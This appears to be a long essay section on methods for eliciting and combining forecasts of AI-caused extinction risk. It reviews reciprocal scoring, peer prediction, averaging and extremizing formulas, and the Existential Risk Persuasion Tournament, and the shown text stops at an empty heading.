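The proof assumes a large pool of rational, risk-neutral forecasters who share a prior and whose evidence is independent given the outcome. It also assumes that each piece of evidence leads to a different probability, so that others can infer the evidence from the forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the guarantee for ordinary prediction markets needs the same independence. However, traders in an ordinary market can eventually check a shared mistake against the outcome, and this market has no such check.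 AI forecasters read many of the same papers, so similar forecasts may reflect one piece of evidence that the market counts many times.

Experiments have tested only simpler versions. Lehmann describes one by Ahlstrom-Vij in which participants traded on the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that paid out at the closing price were as accurate as markets that paid out on the true share, but few participants passed the comprehension check, so the participants may not have noticed the difference. Slamka and colleagues compared three self-resolving designs with an ordinary market, using 78 participants. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

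### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is much easier to explain to participants. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into teams that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median, usually based on the squared distance.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of some disaster is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. Honestly reporting 10% would increase the expected penalty by (0.10 − 0.01)², or 0.0081, compared with reporting 1%. A forecaster who cares only about the prize therefore does best by reporting 1%.

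Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. If α is the weight that a forecaster puts on being right and π is the weight on the prize, the best report is

(α × own belief + π × expected median) / (α + π).

If the forecaster in the example cares equally about the prize and the truth, they should report 5.5%. If the prize matters nine times as much, the best report is 1.9%.

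In their model, each forecaster receives an unbiased estimate of the truth and knows that the others do too. Forecasters therefore expect the others' average to equal their own estimate, so they lose nothing by reporting it honestly. But the model also assumes that forecasters consider every possible value equally likely before seeing any evidence. If they start from a common prior instead, the result changes.

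The example of the experts and the new technology shows why. Suppose the experts belong to two large teams and do not share their evidence. When everyone reports honestly, each team's median is 31% if the technology is dangerous and 3% if it is safe. An alarmed expert thinks safety is more likely, and therefore expects the other team's median to be about 11% and does best by reporting that. Alarmed experts on the other team can reason the same way, which lowers the median further. If everyone follows this reasoning to its end, all the experts report about 4%, whatever evidence they have seen. If they care about the truth as much as the prize, the alarmed experts settle at 19%, which still understates what they believe. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a similar incentive to hedge toward the common prior when forecasters are scored against someone who has not seen their report.

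### When sharing information helps

Sharing evidence within each team largely solves this problem. A team of fifty that pools its observations will almost certainly discover whether the technology is dangerous, and can expect the other team to discover it too. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds an important article in a language that few people read. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should take the article into account.

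However, the other team also has to find the article convincing. A forecaster might give the disaster 10% because she weighs the arguments differently, even though both teams have read the same papers. More reading will not raise the other team's expected median above 1%, so reciprocal scoring rewards her for guessing the consensus.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters don't benefit from assuming that people with strong track records are biased. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the argument using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

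This reply works best for forecasters who regard the other team as equally good judges. They should treat that team's median as evidence and move their own beliefs toward it, which narrows the gap between what they believe and what they report without any dishonesty. The gap remains for forecasters who think they understand something the others have missed. On a sudden break with past trends, a few people may well be in that position, and organisers would want to hear from them. The track records also come mostly from other kinds of question, so they give limited reassurance about the extinction questions on which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring.

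Forecasters might also agree on an answer that takes no work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and each is an equilibrium. If everyone knows that Anna always does the work, the other two have to do it as well to match her number. This solution assumes that anyone who works hard enough will arrive at the same number, which is doubtful for AI risk.

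Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams, to discourage friends on different teams from coordinating their answers. They also suggest having outside judges reward the forecasters whose written reasoning is best, which gives forecasters some reason to put in effort even when they could guess the median without it.

### Tests of reciprocal scoring

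In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to make ten forecasts for the end of that month. The questions covered COVID-19, the weather, share and oil prices, and earthquakes. For each question, participants gave a central forecast and four other percentiles. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 people remained after exclusions. They offered $100 prizes to the five people in one group who came closest to the outcomes, and to the five in another who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters answering the same questions. The third group's prizes were awarded by lottery.

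The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, so a more negative number means greater accuracy.

| Group | People | Central forecast | All five percentiles | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
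| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On central forecasts, people scored against superforecasters did as well as people scored against outcomes, and both groups clearly beat the lottery group. Across all five percentiles, the group scored against outcomes did somewhat better (p = 0.03). An incentive based on other people's forecasts can therefore get paid volunteers to take more care, with little or no loss of accuracy.

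The experiment gave participants little reason to be dishonest, though. Lehmann points out that they were predicting a separate panel of much better forecasters and may have seen the panel as a close substitute for the truth. The instructions encouraged this view by telling participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the experiment did not show what happens when two groups have only each other to predict.

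The median forecasts also suggest that participants had little idea where the superforecasters would differ from them. The group trying to match the superforecasters came closer to the superforecasters' median than the outcome group did on only three of the ten questions. For new COVID-19 cases in India, its median was about 122,000, against 118,000 in the outcome group and 75,000 among the superforecasters. People can't report the consensus in place of their own best guess if they can't tell the two apart. They could do so much more easily on AI risk, where the typical views of different groups are well known.

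A second study, by Karger and colleagues, came closer to a real test. In the summer of 2020, they recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to predict US deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. They gave the forecasters two weeks and paid them according to how close their forecasts were to the other team's median. The teams could not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly by predicted lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both ranked a bundle with a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order near the top.

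Nobody can check what the policies would have done, but the teams also forecast the number of deaths without any sudden change of policy. Their combined median was about 280,000 for 2020, when the recorded toll was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance that the toll would exceed 300,000, but it had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The study had no comparison group paid for accuracy, so reciprocal scoring may not have caused these errors, and later events surprised many forecasters. Still, the study shows that teams can agree closely on how policies compare while badly misjudging the number of deaths.

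After the tournament, 19 of the participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of 15%. Asked why, seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four said they thought the other team might be biased. More than a third of this small group thus admitted some consensus-guessing, despite their good records and strong interest in accuracy, but the distortions were modest.

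### When the incentive backfires

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction in an online game about Halloween. A group of children visits one of two types of house, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each child secretly receives a sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays each child according to everyone's claims. Participants played for 20 or 30 rounds in groups of three or four and could see summaries of earlier claims. The paper analysed 413 of these games and 411 in which people played alone without peer prediction.

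Under one payment rule, honest players could expect $0.91, while players who all claimed the same sweet every time would get $1.20 or $1.50, depending on the sweet. Most players learned to lie together when it paid better than honesty. The researchers also tried rules that removed the simplest forms of collusion or made them pay less than honesty. For instance, unanimous claims could pay $0.15 when honesty paid $0.50. Players stopped making unanimous claims but didn't become truthful. Most of those who played without peer prediction told the truth consistently, even though they had no financial reason to.

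The game made collusion unusually easy, because the same people played together many times and saw the results. Honesty also took little effort, as players only had to report the sweet in front of them. Lehmann argues that this favours a flat payment, whereas forecasting takes research that people may not do without a reward. He also describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee that supports this argument. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from it as clues. People betting on other people's answers did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people betting on the truth. Those who did more tasks guessed more accurately.

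The two results are compatible. An incentive based on other people's answers can increase effort, but it can also give people a new reason to lie. Organisers of a forecasting tournament should therefore worry more about collusion in a small community whose members talk to each other and take part year after year than among strangers who answer once.

### A long-term experiment that lasted a week

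Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested whether frequent feedback from peer prediction could keep forecasters engaged while they wait for an outcome. They recruited 891 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to answer 18 questions about sports, politics, the economy and entertainment. One group was paid by Brier score at the end, a second was paid daily by correlated agreement, a peer-prediction method, and a third was paid both ways. The fourth group received only the Brier payment, but its members learned each day which quartile their peer-prediction scores fell in.

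The two groups with daily payments updated their forecasts more and returned more often than the group with only a Brier payment. The group with daily rankings returned less often than the Brier group, although its most active members updated more. The Brier and ranking groups were generally the most accurate. Mandal and colleagues inferred that combining Brier scores and rankings would work best for longer forecasts, because it would keep people engaged.

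The study ran for only seven days in October 2018, so this inference goes far beyond its data. A typical question asked whether the price of Bitcoin would exceed $6,500 by the following Saturday. No participant had to wait years for an answer, form a view about an unfamiliar technology or consider whether anyone would survive to pay them. Lehmann adds that the average forecast in every group was worse than random guessing. The experiment shows that people check a website more often when it pays them daily, but it provides little evidence on whether peer prediction improves forecasts for 2050.

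### Using peer scores to find good forecasters

Organisers can also apply these formulas retrospectively to forecasts that people made for other reasons. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, did this with 14 sets of human forecasts. They ranked the forecasters by five peer scores, including surrogate scores and correlated agreement, without looking at any outcomes. For each question, they then combined the forecasts of only the top 10% of forecasters, or the top ten if that was more.

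The results were more accurate than those of four existing methods of combining forecasts, on both the Brier and log scores, and the advantage held across the collection. All five peer scores worked about equally well. Lehmann describes the gains as slight but notes that they appeared even on data from the Good Judgment Project, against a strong existing method. He also reports that Atanasov and colleagues combined ordinary scores on resolved questions with peer scores on unresolved ones. In two past tournaments, this combination identified skilled forecasters better than track records alone did, especially early on, when few questions had resolved.

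This is probably because good forecasters are all close to the truth and so tend to resemble one another, while poor forecasters are wrong in many different ways. Wang and colleagues' method needs no outcomes, but it depends on this pattern. If most forecasters share a bias, the highest peer scores will go to those who share it too, and selecting the top 10% will remove the dissenters who were right.

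Scores that measure quality more reliably may also create worse incentives. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) used simulations and real grades to test how well various peer scores reflected how well students marked each other's work. Most scores did poorly compared with simple alternatives, and those that measured quality best were easy to manipulate. Adding a statistical model of how students mark made some scores both more accurate and harder to manipulate. A formula that identifies good forecasters in old data could therefore stop working once forecasters know that their pay depends on it.

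Lehmann dismisses attempts to validate peer scores as incentives by rescoring old forecasts, because most of those forecasts came from tournaments that rewarded accuracy. They don't show what forecasters would have reported if paid for agreement. Wang and colleagues' results do support a more limited use, in which organisers collect forecasts under ordinary scoring and use peer scores only to decide whom to trust before the outcomes are known.

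### From questions with answers to questions without them

All the accuracy results above come from questions whose answers the researchers could eventually look up. Such tests can show whether participants understand a method, work harder under it, or start to collude, and these findings may well carry over to questions that never resolve. Lehmann argues that the right comparison is with asking people for forecasts and paying them a flat fee, because the questions that matter can't be scored against outcomes. By that standard, the reciprocal-scoring experiment is encouraging, but the Halloween game gives reason for caution.

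Accuracy carries over less easily. On the Prolific questions, reciprocal scoring worked because superforecasters knew something about share prices and COVID-19 cases and participants believed they did. If superforecasters know little about the probability of AI-caused extinction, a method that brings everyone closer to the superforecasters' median will produce agreement without accuracy. A peer score can't reveal this, because it depends only on what people report. If two groups' forecasts would be the same whether the risk was 1% or 20%, their scores would be the same too. Panel-voted resolution settles a question by asking what share of a named panel will later agree that something is the case. It has the same limitation whenever the panel could be wrong.

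Researchers could design a harder test with questions that do resolve. They would choose subjects on which the consensus has often been wrong, such as past technological surprises that participants have not heard about, and give some participants good evidence that the reference group lacks. They would then randomly assign participants to reciprocal scoring, a flat fee or scoring against outcomes, and privately ask everyone what they really believed. If the better-informed participants' forecasts still reflected their evidence under reciprocal scoring, the consensus-guessing objection would be much weaker. If their forecasts moved toward the consensus, organisers could measure the shift and would know to collect a private, unscored forecast alongside the scored one.

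## Combining forecasts: averages, medians and extremizing

Organisers who collect forecasts usually want to publish a single number, and the formula they use to combine them can matter as much as who took part. Suppose five people forecast the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and answer 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 12% and 40%. Formulas that researchers use and defend give results from 0.006% to 10.7%. The outcome won't be known in time to show which result was best, so organisers have to choose a formula by asking why the forecasts differ.

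### Four formulas

The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters, which gives 10.7% here. It depends mostly on the highest forecasts. The 40% forecast contributes 8 of the 10.7 percentage points, whereas changing the lowest forecast from one in a thousand to one in a million would barely affect the mean.

The median is the middle forecast, 1%. It would still be 1% if the highest forecaster said 90%, so forecasters at the extremes can't move it by exaggerating. But it can jump if the forecasts near the middle are far apart. If two more people joined and both said 20%, the median would rise from 1% to 12%, while the mean would rise only to 13.4%.

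The geometric mean of odds uses a different scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To combine m forecasts, organisers multiply the odds together, take the mth root and convert the result back into a probability. This is the same as averaging the log-odds:

L = (1/m) × [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₘ/(1 − pₘ))].

In the example the log-odds are −6.9, −5.5, −4.6, −2.0 and −0.4. Their average is −3.9, which corresponds to a probability of 2.0%. On this scale 0.1% is as far from 1% as 10% is from 53%, so very low forecasts have a lot of influence. If the lowest forecaster said one in a million, the result would fall from 2.0% to 0.5%. A forecast of zero would make the result zero, whatever the other forecasters said.

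*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) gives an example in which this influence is desirable. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw a monster. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and splits the rest equally between the other two. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The mean gives that bed only 50%, while the geometric method gives it about 95%.

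Extremizing takes a pooled forecast and moves it further from a reference point, usually 50%. On the log-odds scale, the new value is

E = L₀ + γ(L − L₀),

where L₀ is the log-odds of the reference point and γ, the extremizing factor, is greater than 1. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so with that reference point organisers simply multiply the average log-odds by γ. A factor of 2.5 then turns the example's 2.0% into 0.006%, which is less than a tenth of the lowest individual forecast. With a reference point of 1%, the same factor turns 2.0% into 5.6%.

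| Formula | Result | When it would make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.7% | One forecaster is right, and nobody knows which |
| Median | 1% | Everyone is estimating the same thing, and a few may be badly wrong |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | Everyone has much the same evidence but judges its strength differently |
| Extremized by 2.5 from 50% | 0.006% | Forecasters have partly separate evidence and all started from 50% |
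| Extremized by 2.5 from 1% | 5.6% | Forecasters have partly separate evidence and all started from 1% |

### Shared and separate evidence

Neyman uses a coin to explain the purpose of extremizing. The coin's bias is unknown, and every probability of heads from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Two experts forecast whether tomorrow's flip will land heads. Without evidence, both should say 1/2. After each sees one flip land heads, both should say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3, because they have the same evidence. If they saw separate flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the best combined forecast is 3/4.

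The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds give 2/3 in both cases, because none of them can go outside the range of the individual forecasts. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so organisers need to know where the forecasters got their evidence to decide whether to extremize.

A forecaster's log-odds equal the log-odds they started from plus a number for the strength of their evidence. Averaging log-odds therefore gives the forecast of a hypothetical forecaster whose evidence has average strength. If everyone started from the same probability and their evidence is independent given the outcome, organisers should instead add everyone's evidence to the shared starting log-odds. This is equivalent to extremizing the average by a factor of m, the number of forecasters, with the starting probability as the reference point.

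*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example that meets these conditions. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed one, and two forecasters each see it land heads. The odds that the coin is two-headed start at 1 to 1, and each heads doubles them, so each forecaster should give a probability of 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the odds double twice, to 4 to 1, and the combined forecast should be 4/5.

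Neyman's coin doesn't quite meet the conditions, even when the experts see separate flips. Adding their evidence would again give odds of 4 to 1, but the correct odds are 3 to 1, so the correct extremizing factor is about 1.6 rather than 2. The flips are independent given the coin's bias, but not given the result of tomorrow's flip, which is what the experts are forecasting, because that result would not fully reveal the bias. Forecasters who share no evidence can therefore still add less to each other's forecasts than organisers might expect.

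Satopää and colleagues contrast two explanations of why forecasts differ. If forecasters apply the same reasoning to the same material and make small random mistakes, averaging cancels the mistakes and extremizing is unnecessary. If each forecaster reasons correctly from only part of the evidence, averaging fails to use some of what the group knows. Satopää and colleagues consider the second explanation more realistic for most human forecasts. They define evidence broadly, so two people who watch the same campaign speech have different evidence if one pays attention to the policies and the other to the audience.

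Sometimes no formula can recover what the group knows. Neyman imagines an event that happens only if two random digits, each either 0 or 1, differ. One expert sees the first digit and another sees the second. Each has to forecast 50%, although together they know the answer. Any sensible way of pooling two forecasts of 50% gives 50%, so the experts would have to share their evidence.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

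Two studies published in 2014 made the main empirical case for extremizing. One, by Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues, gave two reasons why the mean of a group's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end mostly push the mean toward the middle. The second is that each forecaster may have only part of the group's information. In their example, quoted in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019), everyone in a group says 60% on the basis of different information, and someone who knew all of it "would have a right to much higher confidence".

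In the other study, Ville Satopää, Baron and colleagues averaged the log-odds and extremized the result away from 50%. Their method was more accurate than several common alternatives on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Extremizing factors between about 1.2 and 3.9 worked best. Neyman reports that a factor of 2 did well on these data and describes extremized log-odds as a state-of-the-art method.

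These results show that extremizing improved those forecasters' scores on those questions, but not why. Forecasts need extremizing when they rest on separate evidence, but also when the forecasters are too cautious. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out how the two causes combine. For two forecasters with independent evidence, the correct factor is 2 if they judge its strength accurately. It rises to 4 if both report half the log-odds that their evidence justifies, and falls to 1 if both report double. A factor fitted to past forecasts therefore reflects both how much the forecasters' evidence overlapped and how confident they were.

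The best factor also depends on how forecasters work together. Lichtendahl and colleagues cite Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters. Such teams are good at sharing information, so each member's forecast already includes much of what the others know.

### Choosing the reference point

Extremizing usually means moving a forecast away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the mean forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have on the whole seen signs of rain, and their combined evidence should raise the forecast above 30%. Moving it away from 50% would lower it instead. The paper therefore defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate, which is how often the event generally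 happens.

Their definition follows from a theorem about averages. In Neyman's example with separate flips, the mean is 2/3 whenever both experts see heads, but tomorrow's flip then lands heads 3/4 of the time. The mean is miscalibrated even though each expert is perfectly calibrated. Satopää and Ungar prove that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated, unless the forecasts never differ or one has all the weight. Such an average is too close to the base rate, and they argue that the median tends to be too.

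For rare events, the choice of reference point can matter more than anything else. The five extinction forecasts have a geometric mean of odds of 2.0%, and the table shows the result of extremizing them by 2.5 from different reference points.

| Reference point | Extremized result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66% |
| 1% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 0.006% |

Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast away from a reference point, so a higher reference point gives a lower result. If everyone started from 0.1%, a pooled forecast of 2.0% means they have found strong evidence of danger, and extremizing raises the forecast further. If they started from 10%, the same 2.0% means they have found evidence of safety, and extremizing lowers it. An organiser who chose the reference point after seeing the forecasts could get almost any answer.

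Unlike rain, AI-caused extinction has no base rate, so the reference point has to be someone's opinion of the probability before considering the evidence. Forecasters may disagree about that as much as about the final answer. A reference point of 50% is particularly hard to defend, because few people would consider extinction from a given cause as likely as not before hearing any arguments.

### When to make a forecast less extreme

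If forecasters share some of their evidence, the best combined forecast may be closer to the base rate than the mean is. Lichtendahl and colleagues call moving the mean toward the base rate anti-extremizing, and illustrate it with loans. Suppose that every default rate is equally likely at first, and that two experts each see what happened to two loans. One saw two defaults and gives the next loan a 75% chance of default. The other saw one default and one repayment and gives it a 50% chance, so the mean is 62.5%.

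If the experts saw four different loans, three of the four borrowers defaulted, and the best combined forecast is 67%. If instead both experts saw the same defaulted loan, there were only three loans and two defaults, and the best combined forecast is 60%. The mean is too high here because it counts the shared default twice. The same two forecasts therefore require extremizing in the first case and anti-extremizing in the second.

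Lichtendahl and colleagues also derive how the correct factor depends on overlap. In a simplified version of their model, all k experts are equally well informed and the correlation between any two experts' evidence is ρ. Once the organisers have converted the forecasts back into amounts of evidence, they should extremize by

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For five experts, the factor is 5 if their evidence is uncorrelated, 2.5 if the correlation is 0.25 and 1 if they all have the same evidence. It approaches 1/ρ as the group grows, so the forecasts of a hundred experts who have read the same papers may need little more extremizing than the forecasts of five. The model uses a slightly different scale from log-odds, so these values are only a guide for the formula with E.

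Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a flexible version of their method on the predictions of three machine-learning programs for about a million home loans and 73,000 used-car purchases. The fitted method moved the mean away from the base rate about 80% of the time and anti-extremized the rest of the time. It had the best average log loss (lower is better) on the home loans, but only narrowly, at 0.2327 against 0.2329 for a fitted log-odds method and 0.2347 for the mean. The researchers chose one of their method's settings using the test data, which gave the method a slight advantage.

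In the same tests, a common extremizing method that ignores the base rate made a weighted mean less accurate on both datasets. Only 8.5% of the loans defaulted and 12.3% of the cars were defective, so 50% was a poor starting point. The researchers could discover this because they had a huge number of known outcomes, which nobody has for human extinction.

### Matching the formula to the situation

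In their August 2026 paper, Tammet and colleagues simulated forecasts whose sources they controlled, so they could calculate the correct combined probability and measure how much accuracy each formula lost.

The mean is correct when each forecast covers a different case and only one case applies. A claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%. Adding the evidence is correct when the forecasters start from the same probability and their evidence is independent given the outcome, as they might be when one program examines a picture and another reads the accompanying text. If both start from 50% and report 80%, the combined forecast should be 94%. The geometric mean of odds is correct when both forecasters have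 the same evidence, or when their evidence is independent but each reports twice the log-odds that their own evidence justifies.

The table shows the loss in average log score, in bits per forecast, when someone uses each formula in three of these situations.

| Actual situation | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Adding the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of two cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
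| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

These small losses accumulate quickly. After 100 bets, a loss of 0.089 bits per bet would leave a gambler who used the mean on forecasts from independent evidence with about 1/478 of the wealth of someone who added the evidence. But for any two forecasts, all three formulas give results on the same side of 50%, so a test that counted only correct yes-or-no predictions would find no difference between them. Such a test would be particularly unhelpful for extinction risk, where a decision may depend on whether the probability is 0.1% or 10%.

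Partly shared evidence is harder to deal with. When two forecasters shared one piece of evidence and each had another of their own, the best extremizing factor was 1.2, but it still lost 0.044 bits per forecast. No single factor could be right in every case because the right adjustment depended on what the shared evidence showed. Tammet and colleagues did not study how to tell which situation applies when nobody has designed it, a problem that organisers of real forecasts always face.

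The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and does not know which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The mean is correct if exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be right. If both forecasts are rough judgements of the same evidence, the geometric mean may well be better. Someone who does not know which expert to trust could be in either situation, which may be why arguments about the two formulas are so hard to settle.

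### From geopolitics to extinction

The best extremizing factor for a geopolitical tournament depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, how cautious they are and how often the events happen. There is little reason to expect any of these to be the same for forecasts of AI-caused extinction.

On a question about next month's election, one forecaster may follow the local newspapers while another studies the polls and a third knows the electoral law, so their evidence is at least partly separate. Forecasts of extinction rest much more on general arguments, which most of the forecasters share. If the correlation between their evidence is 0.8, the formula from Lichtendahl and colleagues gives an extremizing factor of only 1.2 for five forecasters. The evidence used by teams of bots that run on similar AI models may overlap even more.

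AI forecasters also split into camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts because they disagreed about the danger, some concerned and others sceptical. If the camps disagreed only because each had evidence the other lacked, they should converge once they share it. If they started from different probabilities, or weigh the same arguments differently, organisers have no common starting point to extremize from, so the theory behind extremizing does not apply.

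Ordinary pooling also works poorly when forecasters split into camps. Taking medians improved accuracy in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but the median of a group with two camps depends mainly on which camp has more members. In the five-person example, the median is 1% because the sceptics have a majority of one. Recruiting two more concerned forecasters would raise it above 10%.

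Organisers could instead treat the camps as rival theories, using the geometric mean of odds within each camp and a weighted arithmetic mean between them. The first step gives 0.34% for the three low forecasts and 23% for the two high ones. The weighted mean is then 11.8% if both camps are equally likely to be right, and 2.6% if the concerned camp has a 10% chance of being right. The sceptics' own figure hardly affects either result. The probability that the concerned camp is right matters much more, and organisers can at least state and debate it openly. Each camp's share of the participants is a poor estimate of that probability, because it depends on whom the organisers invited.

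Researchers could use technology questions that do resolve to check whether the best extremizing factor is smaller when forecasters relied on the same sources. Without such tests, a factor from geopolitical forecasting is a weak basis for changing an extinction forecast. Applying that factor with a reference point of 50% would be a mistake, because this would move every low forecast toward zero, whatever the evidence behind it.

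### Risk estimates with several steps

Many estimates of AI risk multiply several probabilities together. A forecaster might state the probability that someone builds general AI this century, the probability that people lose control of it if it is built, and the probability that this loss of control leads to extinction. The product is that person's overall forecast, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. To combine several people's forecasts, organisers can take the median of these products, or take the median for each step and multiply the medians.

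The median of people's overall forecasts can differ greatly from the product of their median estimates for each step. Suppose three people estimate a two-step risk. The first gives the steps 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 50% each. Their overall forecasts are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each step is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%. Multiplying the medians can also give too low a figure. If the answers are 20% and 80%, 80% and 20%, and 10% and 10%, the median of the overall forecasts is 16% but the product of the medians is 4%.

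The median of the products is usually better than the product of the medians, because each product is a forecast that somebody holds. The product of the medians can combine one person's view of the first step with another's view of the second, even if those views make no sense together. Organisers can still publish the median for each step to show where people disagree, but they should not multiply those medians.

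The choice between the mean probability and the geometric mean of odds also matters more when a forecast has several steps. Suppose experts give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10 for a single step. The mean probability is about 3.4 times the probability given by the geometric mean of odds. If a second step has the same spread of answers, and the answers to the two steps are unrelated, the mean for both steps together is about 12 times the geometric result.

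A dispute over a 2022 essay concerned which average to use. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which Bates posted on an online forum under the name Froolow, used survey answers about the steps leading to an AI catastrophe to generate many synthetic forecasts of the overall risk. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%, and their ordinary mean was 9.65%. Bates gave 1.6% as the headline figure but put more emphasis on the distribution, which showed a better than even chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had asked for probabilities at which people would be willing to bet.

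In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter called Ross objected that using the geometric mean of odds leads to bad betting decisions. Suppose that pressing a button either wins $80 or loses $20, and that the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of only 9%, below the 20% needed to break even, so a gambler who relied on it would refuse a good bet.

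Ross also pointed out that people can divide the same risk into possible worlds in many ways. Suppose a player picks one of two urns at random and then draws a ball from it, with an overall 10% chance that the ball is dangerous. The urns might contain 9.9% and 10.1% dangerous balls, or 1% and 19%, with an equal chance of picking either urn in both cases. Or the player might have a 10% chance of picking an urn with 99.1% dangerous balls and a 90% chance of picking one with 0.1%. In all three cases, the mean weighted by the chance of picking each urn is 10%, which matches the danger the player faces. The geometric mean of odds, weighted in the same way, would be 10%, 4.6% and 0.3% respectively.

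Bates replied that there was no principled reason to prefer either average for these data, and that both were poor substitutes for the full distribution. A funder might well choose different projects if the risk is probably tiny but possibly very large than if everyone agrees that it is moderate. Ross accepted that distributions can matter but pointed out that their relevance depends on what a project can change. It matters which urn the player has picked if the project can only affect the draw, but dividing the risk by urn may misrepresent the project's value if it can affect the choice of urn.

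Ross's argument about betting is convincing if the synthetic forecasts represent possible worlds with known probabilities. But they came from people's opinions, and some of the spread between opinions is probably error that a pooling formula should reduce. Ross agreed that the geometric mean of odds is reasonable for combining expert opinions, and proposed using it first for each step. The analyst would then calculate the distribution of the overall risk from the remaining uncertainty and take its ordinary mean. This uses each formula where it fits best, but the result depends on how much of the original spread the analyst treats as error, and the survey answers alone do not show how much of it is error.

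Any simulation of this kind also has to keep each person's answers together. Suppose an optimist says 10% for each of two steps and a pessimist says 90% for each. Multiplying each person's answers gives overall forecasts of 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. If the simulation draws the answer to each step separately, it produces 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% equally often, and the mean falls to 25%. Half of these simulated forecasts combine an optimistic answer with a pessimistic one, although neither person holds such a view.

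## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used reciprocal scoring for some of the hardest questions to score, including the probability that AI will cause human extinction. It also included dozens of questions that would resolve sooner, so that researchers could later check whether the most accurate participants held any particular view of extinction. The answers to 38 of these were known by mid-2025.

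Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock planned the tournament in 2021 because they could find no systematic survey of long-term risks, according to Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Many people cited a table of probabilities in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but it gave only Ord's opinions. Definitions of an AI disaster ranged from mild harm to extinction, which made estimates hard to compare, so the organisers spent about six months writing definitions for their questions.

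### Participants, stages and rewards

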